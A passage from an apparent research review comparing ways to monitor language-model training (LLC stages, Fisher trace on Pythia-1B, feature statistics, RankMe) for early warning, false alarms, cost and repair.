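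The post *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* uses the LLC curve to divide the training of a language model with two attention layers and 3 million parameters into five stages. The model first learned pairs of tokens, then longer phrases and token positions. Next it started to build the earlier of the two heads in the induction circuit, then it completed the circuit, and finally it converged. The paper behind the post, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), also identifies stages in other training runs.

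The boundaries lie where the LLC curve is flat, which the post interprets as the point where a structure has finished forming, so they are poorly suited to early warning. A researcher who saw the third stage begin might have expected induction heads in the fourth, but only if they had also measured attention heads and knew the circuit. The LLC also fell during the third stage, although a new structure was forming, and the post offers no explanation for this.

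### A direct test in Pythia-1B

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, come closest to a direct comparison. They compared the shape of the loss landscape with a circuit for matching brackets. After "( [", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "]". They found the circuit using only interventions, so the landscape measurements couldn't influence it. They then measured the landscape around each of Pythia-1B's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLPs) at all 154 checkpoints.

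The main landscape measure was the Fisher trace, which adds up how steeply predictions change as a component's weights move in each direction. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in the Fisher trace had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in how much the component affected the task. The correlation held on a separate set of inputs, but it mostly reflected a trend that all the components shared. The Fisher trace was therefore more useful for detecting when the model was changing than for identifying which component was responsible.

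Two other measures were more specific to individual components. One depends on how sensitive the predictions are to the strength of a component's output, and the other is an LLC-style count of constrained directions. Across all 144 components, the LLC-style count tracked changes in causal effect, but it didn't track the growth of a circuit component that had already formed, which a monitor would need to detect.

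Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual LLC estimator at this scale. Standard settings moved each weight by several times its own size, which changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained model. When the settings were strict enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only the term that keeps samples near the trained weights. They avoided both problems by sampling one component at a time within a region where the predictions stayed the same. Because of these problems, the LLC stages found in small models are weaker evidence that the standard method would work on a large model.

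The bracket task is a fairly demanding test because Pythia-1B learned it only gradually and partly. At the end of training, the model predicted the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time, and it often missed because another opening bracket was also a legal continuation. A circuit that forms suddenly might give clearer results. The study measured whether the two methods agreed. It didn't test which gave earlier warning, and it didn't include feature statistics.

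### The four criteria

The table includes only results that researchers have demonstrated, including some from earlier sections.

| Criterion | Feature statistics | Circuits | RankMe and spectrum slope | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Firing patterns at step 1,000 partly predict which latents last; no ability predicted | Timing of induction heads predicted from batch and sequence size; grokking measures need the finished circuit | Phases matched to abilities afterwards | Stages matched to abilities afterwards |
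| False alarms | 33 of the 37 top-ranked latents did not last | No rate measured | No rate measured | No rate measured |
| Cost | 800 million tokens for a crosscoder covering 32 checkpoints | High to find a circuit; low to score induction heads | About 10,000 texts per checkpoint | Hundreds or thousands of sampling steps per estimate, plus tuning |
| What to repair | Subtracting latents linked to misalignment improved behaviour | Sequence length and repetition in the data affect whether induction heads form | No repair shown | No repair shown |

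No experiment compares all four approaches on the same training run, so we can't use the table to rank them overall. Ji and colleagues compared circuits with landscape measures. Nghiem and colleagues directly compared monitors in fine-tuning, and the ones based on a small SAE missed more of the dangerous checkpoints than one based on how far the activations had moved. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active latents and the effective dimension of the activations both showed the same collapse, but nobody has tested which changed first.

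RankMe clearly takes less compute. Even if each of its 10,000 texts were 2,048 tokens long, one checkpoint would need about 20 million tokens, or 2.6% of what Ge and colleagues used to train a crosscoder. Their crosscoder covers 32 checkpoints, but training it requires running every token through all 32 and then learning from the activations. RankMe's compute does rise with the square of the activation's dimension, which could matter for very large models.

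Feature statistics are more useful for repair, but Wang and colleagues found the latents linked to misalignment by testing latents individually rather than by using a population statistic. Among measures that need no dictionary, identifying dormant neurons has the best evidence of leading to a useful repair, since resetting those neurons improved game-playing agents. RankMe and the LLC have no comparable result in language models.

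### Using population statistics to find circuits

A measure that takes little compute could show when and where to look, and circuit analysis could then explain what changed. Olsson and colleagues' study resembles this. The bump in the loss showed which period of training to examine, and the losses on individual tokens showed that the model had become better at predicting repeated text but worse when a repeated token was followed by something new, such as the first "Mrs Potter" after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley". An induction head would cause both changes. Olsson and colleagues then tested this explanation by altering the architecture.

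Narrowing the search this way also reduces false alarms. Pythia-1B has 144 components and 153 intervals between checkpoints, so there are 22,032 possible changes to test. If each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, the expected number is about 22. If RankMe or another measure first narrows the search to three intervals, 432 tests remain and the expected number falls to about 0.4. This works only if researchers choose the intervals without looking at the components they will test.

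Feature statistics could serve as an intermediate step between whole-network measures and circuit analysis. Suppose RankMe changes sharply between two checkpoints. Training a crosscoder on those two and a few of their neighbours would take much less compute than covering the whole run, and could show which groups of latents grew or shrank. Researchers could then switch those latents off to find the ones that affect an ability. Ge and colleagues used crosscoders and then switched off latents in this way to study grammar in Pythia-160M, but they trained their crosscoder on checkpoints from the whole run and chose the grammar task in advance.

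To act on a warning, a developer would also need to decide beforehand what range of values is acceptable and what to do when a value falls outside it. The developer might filter the data or return to an earlier checkpoint, then check that the problem doesn't come back. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a similar procedure and reports that no published system carries out the whole procedure at scale.

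The main risk of starting with a whole-network measure is missing a small but important change. If a new ability reduces the loss by 2 nats on one token in 100,000, the average loss falls by only 0.00002 nats. RankMe could also easily miss such a change if it affects only directions with little variance. Developers worried about a particular ability would therefore do better to test for it, or for a circuit known to support it, at every checkpoint, whatever the whole-network measures show.
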